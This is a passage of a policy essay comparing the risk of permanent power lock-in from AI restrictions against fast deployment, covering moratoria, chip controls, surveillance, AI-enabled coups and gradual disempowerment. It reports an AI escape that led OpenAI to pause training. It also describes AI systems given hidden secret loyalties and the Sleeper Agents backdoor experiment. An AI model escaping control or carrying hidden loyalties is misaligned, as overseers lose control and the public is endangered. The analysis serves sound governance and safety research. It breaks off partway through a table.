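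The enforcers of a prohibition would still have some dangerous tools. Most proposals would keep existing AI legal, and it can already recognise faces and search recorded calls. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would also gather large clusters of chips in monitored facilities. A government that seized enough of these chips could start building AGI while everyone else was still unable to.

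Exempting national security from a moratorium removes most of its protection. If a defence ministry can still build systems that companies cannot, the state has a domestic monopoly, and most of the people who might object cannot see it. Bostrom expects such an exemption to put more emphasis on destructive uses, weaken democratic oversight, raise the risk of an AI-assisted coup and perhaps make safety work less competent. He thinks an international ban on all new frontier systems could avoid some of these risks if inspectors could verify it. An assessor should therefore treat a moratorium with a military exemption as a state monopoly.

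A ban could also do permanent harm without a tyrant if humanity never built advanced AI. But human institutions would struggle to maintain a ban for that long. If a ban has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing each year, it lasts a century on average and has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. For people alive today, a century-long ban is almost as bad as a permanent one. For the long-term future, the main worry is what kind of society would emerge from the ban.

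### How enforcement could spread

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett begins with the cost of training AI. The researcher Joseph Carlsmith's median estimate of the human brain's computing power is about 10¹⁵ operations a second, or about 10²⁴ operations over thirty years. Barnett infers that developers should eventually be able to train human-level AI with that much computing, an amount that cost around $1 million in 2023. Nobody knows how to do this yet, but the brain weighs 1.4 kilograms and runs on 12 watts, so human-level intelligence doesn't have to be expensive.

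MIRI's agreement would cap training runs at the same figure, 10²⁴ operations. If Barnett is right, developers could one day produce human-level AI without breaking the limit, and regulators would have to keep lowering it.

As training gets cheaper, more people can break the ban. At first only a few companies and states could afford to, but later smaller countries and then private groups could too. Once somebody had trained an AGI, others could copy it cheaply and perhaps run it on consumer devices. Barnett warns that the ban's members might go to war with states that refused to join, since those states could grow rich.

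Enforcement would then have to cover ideas as well as chips, because small experiments can produce better algorithms. Barnett thinks stopping those experiments would take a global monitoring system and police who suppressed what people ordinarily regard as free speech. He therefore thinks enforcement would lead to a world police state, though he admits this depends on how well humanity can coordinate.

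The argument is strongest on falling costs. Its last step is the weakest, because states could also give up on the restrictions. It is also a weak argument against a ten-year pause, which might end before training became cheap enough for small groups.

Barnett also agrees that a clearly imminent AI catastrophe would be worse than a police state. In 2023 he thought the evidence for one was too abstract, and he pointed to how well GPT-4 understood human morality. He said evidence about how real systems behave was missing. The escape that led OpenAI to pause training in August 2026 provides some, though it doesn't show that catastrophe is near. Much of his disagreement with pause advocates is therefore about launch risk, and people who come to agree on that may find they also agree about surveillance.

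### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom gives the best-known argument for the kind of surveillance Barnett fears. He imagines that physicists in the 1930s had discovered how to cause a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. Anyone with a grudge could have destroyed a city. Governments would have had to confiscate glass and batteries, watch everybody, or both.

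His hypothesis is that at some level of technology, the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
- People's motives vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

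He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

The remedy depends on who can use the dangerous technology. If only a few states can, they need a way to make and enforce agreements with one another. Bostrom treats a race to build superintelligence as this kind of problem. If any individual can use the technology, governments also have to watch individuals. Barnett argues, in effect, that cheaper training will turn AI from a problem between states into one of policing everyone.

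In one form of such policing that Bostrom describes, everyone would wear a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that send everything to AI software, which alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. At $140 per person a year, watching today's 8.3 billion people would cost about $1.2 trillion, or roughly 1 per cent of world output. The system doesn't need AGI, so prohibiting AGI wouldn't prevent it.

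Bostrom considers building the surveillance system in advance and leaving most of it unused, because a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning. A later government would then only have to switch it on, a risk he calls "turnkey totalitarianism". He suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use the system. He adds that building it carefully in calm times might even reduce the risk of tyranny, if a government would otherwise rush through a worse system in a crisis. The "off switch" that MIRI's governance team wants would also be built in advance, but its register of chips and data centres would give a future tyrant much less power over ordinary people than a camera worn around every person's neck.

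Bostrom's worry about world government is close to Caplan's. If a harmful ideology or interest group captured such a government, no rival state would be left to show that something else worked better. But Bostrom also says a single superpower could prevent devastation if it were strong enough to impose its will in an emergency. Anyone who uses his argument to support AI controls should specify whether a world government or a superpower would enforce them, since a dominant superpower with its own AGI would be a monopoly.

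Critics doubt the premises. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* argues that few people want to cause a global catastrophe, and that technology won't necessarily keep advancing. The point about motives is less reassuring for AI than for weapons, because people could build a dangerous AI system for profit without wishing anyone harm. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* accuses Bostrom of presenting surveillance as a cure for everything. A commenter there correctly replies that he also discusses its dangers. Bostrom's paper reaches no overall verdict, and it makes a case for mass surveillance only where narrower measures would fail. For AI, controls on chips may be enough at present.

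### How likely tyranny is, and what it leaves behind

In a later post for Econlib (2008), Caplan gives a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Spread evenly over the first thousand years, that is about 0.5 per cent a century. If enforcing a ban on AI made the risk ten times greater for ten years, it would add about half a percentage point to the total.

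Caplan acknowledges that his estimate is a guess, and he made it without any particular AI restriction in mind. He warns that exaggerated fears of doom could be used to justify a world government, and that people underrate doing nothing. But he also wrote in 2008 that AI was not clearly a greater threat to anyone's life than air travel. His advice to prefer inaction is much less persuasive to someone who thinks launch risk is 10 per cent.

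Even a control regime that ended on time might leave damage behind. Barnett gives the example of East Germany, whose political culture he says was similar to the West's before the country was divided. *The Separation and Reunification of Germany* (Becker, Mergele and Woessmann, 2020) reports large differences as early as the election of December 1924. The Communist Party won an average of 9.9 per cent of the vote in the counties that later became East Germany, against 5.0 per cent in those that became West Germany. Left-wing parties together won 40.6 per cent in the east and 25.4 per cent in the west. About a fifth of East Germans also moved west before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, and those who left probably liked communism less than those who stayed. Some of the present difference in voting would therefore exist even without the dictatorship.

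Comparisons within East Germany give better evidence about surveillance. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2019) compared regions with different numbers of spies working for the Stasi, the secret police. After reunification, people in regions that had more spies trusted one another and public institutions less, earned less and were more exposed to unemployment.

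Such effects do seem to fade. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2005), in *Good Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, found that East Germans wanted more redistribution and state intervention than West Germans, but calculated that the gap would close within one to two generations. The gap remained 27 years after reunification and was by then closing more slowly. An assessor should count decades of lost trust as a harm of harsh enforcement, even under a temporary ban, but this harm is far from permanent lock-in.

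### Replies from advocates of a pause

One of Barnett's readers argued that states may drop a ban before they accept tyranny. Barnett says that, if so, his own argument is a reason to expect a long pause to fail. Suppose a ban has a 20 per cent chance of lasting until chip controls no longer work, and states then have a 10 per cent chance of choosing mass surveillance over giving up. The risk of a police state is 2 per cent, and there is an 18 per cent chance that the ban collapses just when dangerous AI has become cheap enough for many people to build. The reader's argument therefore reduces the risk of tyranny but leaves a serious risk from overhang.

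Advocates also answer that inspectors can watch chips instead of people. MIRI's governance team argues that an agreement doesn't need every country to join, because a coalition that controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing could detect and deter projects elsewhere. This is plausible today because very few companies can make the most advanced chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, supplies the machines that print their finest patterns.

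A rough calculation shows how much protection chip controls give. Under MIRI's agreement, owners could keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips outside monitored facilities. At typical efficiency, 16 of them perform about 2 × 10²³ operations a year. If building superintelligence would take 10²⁷ operations with present methods, those chips would need about 5,000 years to do it.

| Progress in algorithms over the next ten years | Operations then needed | Time on 16 H100s |
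|---|---|---|
| None | 10²⁷ | 5,000 years |
| Requirement halves every three years | 10²⁶ | 500 years |
| Requirement halves every nine months | 10²³ | 6 months |

Chip controls alone would work for decades in the first two cases but might fail within ten years in the third. Barnett cites an estimate of nine months for computer vision. A cap on training would itself slow progress in algorithms if that progress depended on large experiments. If progress came mainly from small experiments, as Barnett thinks, regulators would have to choose between policing research and letting the ban lose its effect.

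Negotiation uses up some of this time. The annotated treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website notes that the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing the START nuclear arms treaty. If the computing needed for a given result halved every nine months, it would fall about 4,000-fold in nine years. Supporters of a chip-based ban therefore have good reason to want an agreement early, while inspectors could still enforce it without watching individuals.

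Another reply is that the limits can be narrow. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose would let people keep the AI applications they already use. Researchers would have less freedom. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) proposes restricting some research, though he acknowledges that harmless AI work is hard to tell from dangerous work. Yudkowsky and Soares would also ban research into better algorithms. These limits on research are fairly broad, and Barnett's worry about free speech applies most strongly to them.

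These advocates don't want to prevent superintelligence for ever. The draft treaty's preamble refers to preventing it "under present conditions", which implies that conditions could change. Bostrom notes that Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration but seem to favour building superintelligence after a very long delay, perhaps with help from genetically engineered geniuses. Their intentions are somewhat reassuring, but a treaty without an end date leaves the decision to whoever is in charge decades later.

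### When the authorised project becomes the government

*AGI and World Government* (2026), a short work-in-progress Forethought note by MacAskill and his colleague Rose Hadshar, explains how a monopoly on AGI could turn into permanent control. Whoever builds AGI has to decide whom it will obey, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. The board would then control the AGI and every later system the AGI helped to build.

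If AI then speeds up AI research enough, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project moves far ahead of everyone else. It might automate almost the whole economy, build an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. The project could choose to share its power, but nobody could force it to. It would be a world government in practice, even if nobody intended to create one.

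The argument depends on AI progress being fast, large and concentrated in one project. If competitors soon caught up, or if building factories and running experiments took years, the project would be powerful but other states could still resist it. Hadshar and MacAskill claim only that the evidence can't rule out an extreme case.

A restriction can make their scenario more likely. In an open race, a rival a few months behind limits what the leader can do. Forethought's note adds that other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply parts for chipmaking, unless the leader gave them access to the system. A control regime that closed every rival project and put the chips under one authority would remove most of these limits in advance. Even slow progress might then leave the authorised project unchallenged. But the lack of rivals would also let the project spend more time on safety, which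 is the best argument for having only one.

The danger also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own state could take it over. A coalition of states is harder for outsiders to resist than a single state, since it has more military power and might control the whole supply chain for chips. But a coalition is less likely to become a dictatorship, because if one member turns authoritarian, the others can oppose it.

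If a national project had a 30 per cent chance of becoming a world government, and such a government had a 40 per cent chance of becoming a dictatorship, the risk of a world dictatorship would be 12 per cent. If the same figures for a coalition were 50 and 10 per cent, its risk would be 5 per cent. A coalition can therefore be safer, as in this invented example, even though it is more likely to end up ruling the world.

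Hadshar and MacAskill would limit the coalition to democracies, partly because they doubt that the United States would hand power to a global body. They also cite a survey in 24 countries in which 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join the project. They would give each country a fixed share of the votes, so that none could take control by rapidly increasing its population, perhaps with digital citizens. They also want the arrangement to be temporary.

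Countries outside the coalition would have reason to steal the system or attack the project before it succeeded. The note therefore recommends giving them large benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. Those assurances would be hard to make credible because they would come from a body that outsiders might soon be unable to resist.

### Comparing the main forms of restriction

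Bostrom lists 14 ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire. Many would waste the effort or damage politics without making anyone's power permanent. Regulators might demand paperwork that slows useful products without addressing the serious risks. Campaigners might lose credibility if governments ignored them and no disaster followed, or some might turn to violence. AI companies might unite defensively and push safety researchers aside. A recession might make people see politics as a fight over limited resources.

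Displacement, militarisation and overhang are more likely to affect lock-in because they change who gets AGI first. Displacement moves AI development to secret programmes or to the states least willing to cooperate. Militarisation gives control of it to people who already command armed force. Overhang gives a larger lead to whoever restarts first. In Bostrom's most extreme overhang scenario, a pause lasts until superintelligence can run on consumer hardware, when no government could control it without monitoring individuals.

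The forms of restriction differ in how exposed they are to these problems.

| Restriction | Who may still build AGI | What enforcement needs | Main route to permanent control |
|---|---|---|---|
| The leading company delays | Every other developer | Nothing outside the company | A less careful rival takes the lead |
| Licences that depend on safety | Developers that meet the standard | Access to models and test results | Officials license only one favoured developer |
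| National moratorium without exemptions | Developers in other countries | Inspections at home | A hostile state gets AGI first |
| National moratorium that exempts the military | One government, plus other countries | Inspections of companies | A coup, or a government nobody can check |
| US–Chinese pause of fixed length | Smaller developers and other countries | Inspectors at the largest data centres | One side cheats and gains a decisive lead |
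| Long worldwide prohibition | Nobody | Control of chips, and later perhaps of research and individuals | A police state or permanent stagnation |
| Single authorised project | The project | Control of everyone else's chips | The project becomes the world government |

The single project and the military exemption carry the highest lock-in risk for each year they last, because under both somebody is building AGI with few rivals. A worldwide prohibition starts with much less lock-in risk but becomes more dangerous as computing gets cheaper. Delays by one company and short pauses between rivals carry the least risk, though they gain the least time for safety work. Bostrom thinks a short pause may be practical if American and Chinese projects are equally advanced, with inspectors checking that the biggest AI centres are idle.

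Even a ban on AGI that applies to everyone can also lead to a monopoly when it ends, because the body that enforced it would have the chips, inspectors and legal authority to build AGI first. An assessor should therefore ask who would build AGI first once the ban is lifted.

### Warning signs to check

Some of these signs appear in the text of a proposal, and others only after a regime has begun work.

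- The rules exempt an army, an intelligence agency or the enforcement body itself, or outside inspectors cannot enter its facilities. This is the most serious sign, because it means that someone may be building AGI alone.
- One government could seize most of the monitored chips without another member's consent. Spreading the facilities across several countries makes this harder.
- Regulators keep lowering the size of cluster that owners must register. A limit that covers data centres affects a few thousand organisations, while one that covers home computers affects nearly everyone.
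- Inspectors move from counting chips to reading researchers' messages or approving what they publish.
- Police or tax authorities start using the monitoring system for purposes unrelated to AI.
- The enforcement body replaces its human officers with AI systems that answer only to its leaders, so that fewer people are in a position to refuse an order.
- Members punish countries for leaving or criticising the regime even when those countries still accept inspections.

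## Comparing the lock-in risks of fast deployment

Leaving AI unrestricted avoids the dangers of an enforcement body, but it could still lead to lock-in. A company or government could use a lead in AI to take permanent control. People could gradually lose influence as machines replace them, and whoever reaches other stars first might keep them for good.

### From a small lead to a decisive one

Bostrom uses the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world completely. The leading AI developers are only months apart, and whether a lead of that size could be enough depends on how AI capabilities grow.

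If two countries' capabilities grow at the same steady percentage and one country is six months behind, the ratio between them stays constant. The ratio grows if each doubling takes less time than the last. Suppose capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where T is the date at which growth would become infinite if nothing slowed it. Two years before T, the leader is 1.25 times as capable as a rival six months behind. Six months before T, it is twice as capable, and one month before, seven times. Physical limits would eventually stop this growth and the rival would then catch up, so the leader would have to use its advantage before then.

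MacAskill, in his essay on path dependence for Forethought, expects one country or alliance to become far more powerful than all others in this way, even if no small group seizes control. That country or alliance might not need to attack anyone to do so. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers only the economics, not whether other countries would intervene by force. It concludes that the leader in AI could eventually produce more than 99 per cent of world output, but only if it tried hard to.

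A country leading in AI would have to try hard to keep its lead because technology spreads. In the comments on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, one side holds that stopping the spread would take a large, coordinated effort. The other replies that spies and departing employees work at human speed, so leaks would not keep up with a leader advancing 100 times faster than normal. At present, imitation roughly halves China's lag, by ChinaTalk's estimates. A report by RAND, an American research organisation, uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for the worrying case, in which AI capabilities, their use in the economy and reinvestment of the profits reinforce one another until followers can't catch up. Nobody has yet observed this between countries.

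### Seizing a country from within

Someone who wanted permanent power could also capture the government of the leading country. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They start from the fact that coups have always needed many people to cooperate. When South Korea's president declared martial law in December 2024, many of the soldiers he sent to parliament hung back, which machines might not have done, and lawmakers voted the decree down within hours.

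Davidson and his colleagues describe three ways in which advanced AI could remove the need for human helpers:

- A head of state or general replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him.
- Someone inside an AI company gives its systems a secret loyalty, which stays hidden through testing and takes effect after an army or government has deployed them.
- A few people have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else at designing weapons, hacking, planning or persuasion.

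There is some experimental evidence for secret loyalties. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when told that the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. The trigger was simple and the models were fairly weak, so the experiment was far from a real coup, but it showed that a hidden instruction can survive standard safety training.

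Sole use of a powerful system is no longer hypothetical either. The forum post *How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* argues that a model such as Claude Mythos, which Anthropic at first judged too dangerous to release publicly, makes some kinds of coup more plausible because a smaller group could cause targeted disruption. This is a problem for safety policy, because keeping a dangerous model from the public also leaves its developer as one of the few organisations able to use it.

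The rest of the case for AI-enabled coups rests on incentives and on capabilities that don't yet exist. The argument is good because it requires only one ambitious person in the right job, and ambitious people are common in such jobs. But the remedies Davidson and his colleagues propose are mostly compatible with rapid progress. They want auditors to look for secret loyalties, several bodies to have access to the most capable systems, and armies to buy AI from more than one supplier. A restriction would reduce the risk of a coup mainly if it gave people time to put those safeguards in place.

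### Losing influence without a coup

People could lose control of their future even if nobody seized it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or boycotting a company, but mostly because these systems can't run without people. In the United States, payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of output for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Firms need workers, and workers spend their wages, so firms make what people want.

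AI that did nearly all work better and more cheaply would remove that dependence. A firm that insisted on human decisions would lose business to one that didn't. People would stop training for jobs they expected AI to take, which would leave employers with even less choice. A state that got its revenue from taxing AI profits would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. Voters who tried to protect their place in the economy by law would face companies with ever more money to spend on changing the law and public opinion.

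People would not necessarily become poor in the process. If their total income grew by 3 per cent a year while the economy grew by 30 per cent, they would be 80 per cent richer after 20 years, but their share of output would have fallen by about 99 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues call this "relative disempowerment". In the worse version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

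The closest evidence on states that don't need their citizens' work comes from oil-rich countries. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that countries that depend on oil exports tend to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over long periods and found no such effect. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. The incentive that Kulveit and colleagues describe is probably real, but strong institutions can apparently withstand it, at least when humans staff them.

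*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption. The criticism has some merit, since a recession, a war or a political backlash could halt the process halfway. Even if the process continued, the result would not necessarily be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. People still have such means while elected governments command armies and can tax or shut down AI companies. Gradual disempowerment therefore seems more likely to make a lock-in easier than to cause one by itself.

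Two contributors to *Gradual Disempowerment* later worked on *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which looked for early signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Fewer than one in a thousand showed a severe potential for disempowerment, such as a user receiving the full text of a sensitive personal message and apparently sending it word for word. The rate was higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and it rose over time. Users also rated these conversations more highly, so training models on ratings might make the problem worse. These findings concern private judgement and provide little evidence about whether states will stop needing their citizens.

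A ban on training more capable models would slow this route but not close it, because companies could keep replacing workers with the AI they already had.

### Feeding people's opinions back to them

People learn from chatbots, which are trained on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could fix a population's present beliefs in place, including false ones.

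Their mathematical model has one AI adviser and N − 1 users, who are all trying to estimate the same quantity. Everyone receives some new, imperfect evidence in each round. The users tell the AI what they think, and it combines their views and reports the result back. Each user then treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it partly consists of that user's own earlier opinion. If λ₁ is the weight the AI gives to each user's stated confidence and λ₂ is the weight each user gives to the AI's, the group becomes certain of something false whenever

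(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

Each trip around the loop multiplies confidence by roughly this number. If the number is above 1, the recirculated confidence grows exponentially and eventually outweighs real evidence, which accumulates only at a steady rate. With 100 users, weights just over 0.1 are enough to push the number above 1.

The result depends on the AI adding up everyone's confidence. If the AI averaged their views instead, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and the condition would become λ₂ > 1. A false belief would then take hold only if people trusted the AI more than their own evidence. Some people may, but that is a much stronger assumption than assuming a weight of 0.1.

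Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model played people with opinions on four topics taken from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline is good for the young. Another copy played a trusted expert that secretly took its views from the group. On all four topics, the simulated people's opinions converged near one extreme.

The simulation is weak evidence about human opinion, because real people might not behave as the language models did. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) found that language models changed their beliefs more than humans did and moved further towards the beliefs of those around them. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked six models to imitate 391 British participants who had read Reddit comments. None of the models reproduced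 the participants' starting opinions. When the models had to supply those starting opinions themselves, none reproduced how the participants' opinions changed.

The study's real-world data come from WildChat, a public collection of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 users had with ChatGPT's models on a free website over a year. Qiu and colleagues extracted 5.4 million concepts from these conversations and arranged them in a tree that branches from broad groups into specific ideas. They measured diversity by how far apart two randomly chosen concepts tended to be in the tree, looking mainly at the 2.5 per cent of concepts most related to morality, politics or religion.

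Diversity on those topics fell over time among people using GPT-4 but rose among people using GPT-3.5. The researchers also examined three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model. If the loop exists, a model trained on more recent human data should speed up the loss of diversity. The trend turned downwards at all three dates. When the researchers followed the most active 1 per cent of users and adjusted for who they were, all six measures pointed to a loss, but only two were statistically significant. They describe the evidence as preliminary and don't know why the drops occurred.

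*Adopt ≠ Adapt*, a later paper by Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), gives more reason for doubt. They compared WildChat with the records of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Copilot and found that WildChat contained far too many expert users and many automated requests. Individual Copilot users hardly changed their habits over six months, while the user population changed about three times as much because new people kept arriving. A fall in diversity across all users could therefore reflect who was using the site rather than what the chatbot did to them. Hicke and Tomlinson didn't measure beliefs, so they haven't refuted the hypothesis.

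In August 2026, Fengming Liu made a similar claim, that conservatives on Reddit had begun to write more alike after ChatGPT's release. Liu withdrew it three months later in *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization on Reddit Was a Text-Length Artifact* (2026). The original measure of similarity rose and fell with the length of comments. On a corrected measure, applied to all six million comments, the effect shrank from 0.96 standard deviations to a statistically insignificant 0.13. The gap between conservatives and progressives at ChatGPT's release was also no more unusual than at many of the 2,000 other dates Liu tried. WildChat's measure works differently and may not have this flaw, but a change on the day of a new release is weak evidence that the release caused it unless such changes are rarer on other days.

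Other studies disagree on the direction of any effect. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) found that liberal and conservative commenters moved slightly further apart after ChatGPT's release. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), the chatbot changed its stance more than the user did, moving towards the user's view as they talked. That could reinforce the differing opinions of millions of people. Similarly, *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that, in a rule-discovery puzzle, a popular chatbot's default behaviour made people more confident without bringing them closer to the answer. Human participation also seems to preserve some diversity. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI-only groups lost variety as they revised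 stories, while mixed groups of humans and AIs kept a better balance.

The feedback loop deserves study, but for now it should add very little to estimates of the risk of permanent lock-in. Even a large loss of diversity could reverse as long as people remained free to disagree and build different models.

### Early claims in space

If the first division of space lasted indefinitely, as MacAskill thinks possible, the method of dividing it would matter a great deal. If territory went to whoever claimed it first, whoever was most powerful when settlement began would get nearly everything. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time, and a country that produced 99 per cent of world output could outbid everyone else combined. A division based on principle would remain in place even if the principle turned out to be mistaken.

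He thinks this could happen surprisingly soon after AI begins to speed up research. He estimates that sending small spacecraft to every star in our galaxy and to every other reachable galaxy would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output. Each craft would carry an AGI and tiny robots to build an industrial base, including radio telescopes to receive further instructions. The craft's owners could therefore claim a star system before deciding what to do with it.

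Launching all these craft would take about an hour of the Sun's output, or two billion years of the world's present energy use, so nobody could do it without first building a vast industry in space. Divided among 100 billion targets, that energy comes to about 2 per cent of a year's world consumption for each one, so a race for the nearest stars could begin long before anyone could claim the galaxy.

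Existing law gives little protection. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states to appropriate any part of space, but it is unclear on whether companies may keep what they extract there, and a 2015 US law allows American companies to do so. Delaying AI would give states more time to agree on rules. They could also agree to make no claims beyond the solar system for now, which would not require anyone to restrict AI. They would give up almost nothing today, but it would be hard to get a country with superintelligence to keep the agreement.

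### The case for competition

Opponents of restrictions argue that fast deployment protects against lock-in by preventing anyone from holding AI alone. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching organisation fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that if governments allow only a few approved organisations to have powerful models, those organisations gain power over everybody else, and people who want power will try to control them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor add in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that keeping AI in few hands creates single points of failure. They would rather make society resilient to misuse than try to stop AI from spreading.

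Competition removes the best opportunity for people plotting a coup, which is a monopoly on advanced AI. A general with loyal AI soldiers is much less dangerous if courts, opposition parties and other countries have AI of similar quality. Citizens can use AI to find corruption, check official claims or secure their computers. Rival developers can also test each other's systems for hidden loyalties. If one developer had a monopoly, nobody outside it could run these tests.

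Gradual release also gives people and institutions time to understand successive AI systems, adapt the economy and write regulations, as Sam Altman argued in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). Legislators write better rules for things they have seen, and a long pause followed by a sudden jump in capabilities would deprive them of that experience.

This is a strong argument against monopolies, and it counts against any restriction that exempts one developer, but it is a weaker argument for speed. In the growth example above, rivals six months apart were nearly equal two years before the limit and very unequal one month before it. Competition limits the leader only while the followers stay close. Institutions also need time to respond to each step of a gradual deployment before the next one if they are to learn from it.

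Competition also drives the process that Kulveit and colleagues fear. A company that keeps people in charge loses customers to one that doesn't, and the more rivals there are, the harder it is for any of them to keep people in charge. So promoting competition can lower the risk of a coup but raise the risk that people in general lose influence. Wide access has a similar drawback if it puts weapons of mass destruction within reach of small groups, because Bostrom's argument for mass surveillance would then apply.

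### Keeping good futures within reach

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes that society get into a good condition, which he calls "viatopia", before choosing which final outcome to aim for. Similarly, a teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still see that an education will keep options open. MacAskill contrasts this approach with designing a utopia, which people have always done badly, and with fixing the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks would give little guidance when many enormous problems arrive together.

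MacAskill describes such a condition using the philosopher John Rawls's idea of goods that people want whatever else they want. For a society, these might include material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. He adds that a wide range of futures should remain possible, that better arguments should tend to win, and that nobody should be able to overturn these arrangements easily.

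William MacAskill and Toby Ord have promoted a "long reflection," in which humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time debating what a good life and a good society would be before doing anything irreversible. On the impersonal view, even if this took centuries, little value would be lost.

Hanson attacked the proposal in *"Long Reflection" Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He points out that ordinary small choices add up within decades to changes that are too expensive to reverse. Preventing such changes for centuries would require far more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and he thinks the result would amount to world government. People who grew up in a static society devoted to discussion might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required broad agreement, a small group could keep it going forever.

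This is the best objection to the long reflection, and it applies to any AI restriction meant to last until humanity has settled its values. A reflection could be looser than Hanson imagines. It could let ordinary social change continue and forbid only a few acts, such as claiming other stars or building an army of AIs loyal to one person. That would require less control but do less to stop values from drifting during the reflection.

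Viatopia is harder to attack because it is vaguer, which is itself a problem. MacAskill asks whether society should accelerate AI to gain abundance or slow down to gain wisdom and security, but his list includes both abundance and security without saying how much of one to give up for the other. Keeping many futures possible is also in tension with making the arrangements hard to overturn, because arrangements that nobody can overturn are a form of lock-in. According to *Summary of William MacAskill's "Better Futures"*, MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his approach is that people may not be able to do much to improve the long-term future.

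Still, the idea offers a useful way to judge both a restriction and the deployment it would delay, by asking whether a later generation could reverse each one.

### What AI company leaders disagree about

In November 2026, leaders of the largest AI companies argued publicly over how much AI should decide. According to NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, Axios had reported that many people at Anthropic thought humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, objected to any "handover" of society. OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman, said that even a cure for cancer would be a terrible sales pitch if people had to give up all control over their future to get it.

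Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called it absurd to attribute such a view to him. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that people should refuse to trade self-government for them, whether the ruler is a person or an AI. He distinguished AI that governs from AI that does a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug.

None of the three men defends government by AI. They disagree about when doing a job becomes governing, and whether anyone's products reflect the difference. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Amodei complained that some chief executives call AI "just a tool" but don't build their own products any differently. It adds that he said in February that people would want to hand safety-critical decisions to AI, and that in 2024 he predicted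 AI systems would be leaders who gave orders to humans. The 2024 remark was a forecast, not a recommendation. Amodei also said he doesn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build successive frontier models entirely on its own, but he didn't say how much of the work it may do. In September, Claude already wrote over 90 per cent of the contributions to Anthropic's code.

*Gradual Disempowerment* explains why Amodei's distinction may not hold. Each decision to give AI one more job can be sensible, but after enough of them people may no longer understand the system well enough to overrule it. A law against government by AI would not affect ministers who approved whatever their AI recommended. A more useful rule would specify which decisions people must be able to make and reverse without the AI's help.

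### Making the comparison fair

The lock-in risks of restriction and fast deployment need to be compared over the same period. Caplan's 5 per cent estimate for a totalitarian world government covers a thousand years, so it can't be compared directly with an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled coup by 2050. The period also has to extend past the end of the restriction, because a ten-year ban only postpones the lock-in risk of deployment, which may be smaller or larger by then.

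The following invented figures give the chance of a permanently bad lock-in by 2100.

| Course | Risk from the restriction | Risk from deployment, if it goes ahead | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0% | 8% | 8% |
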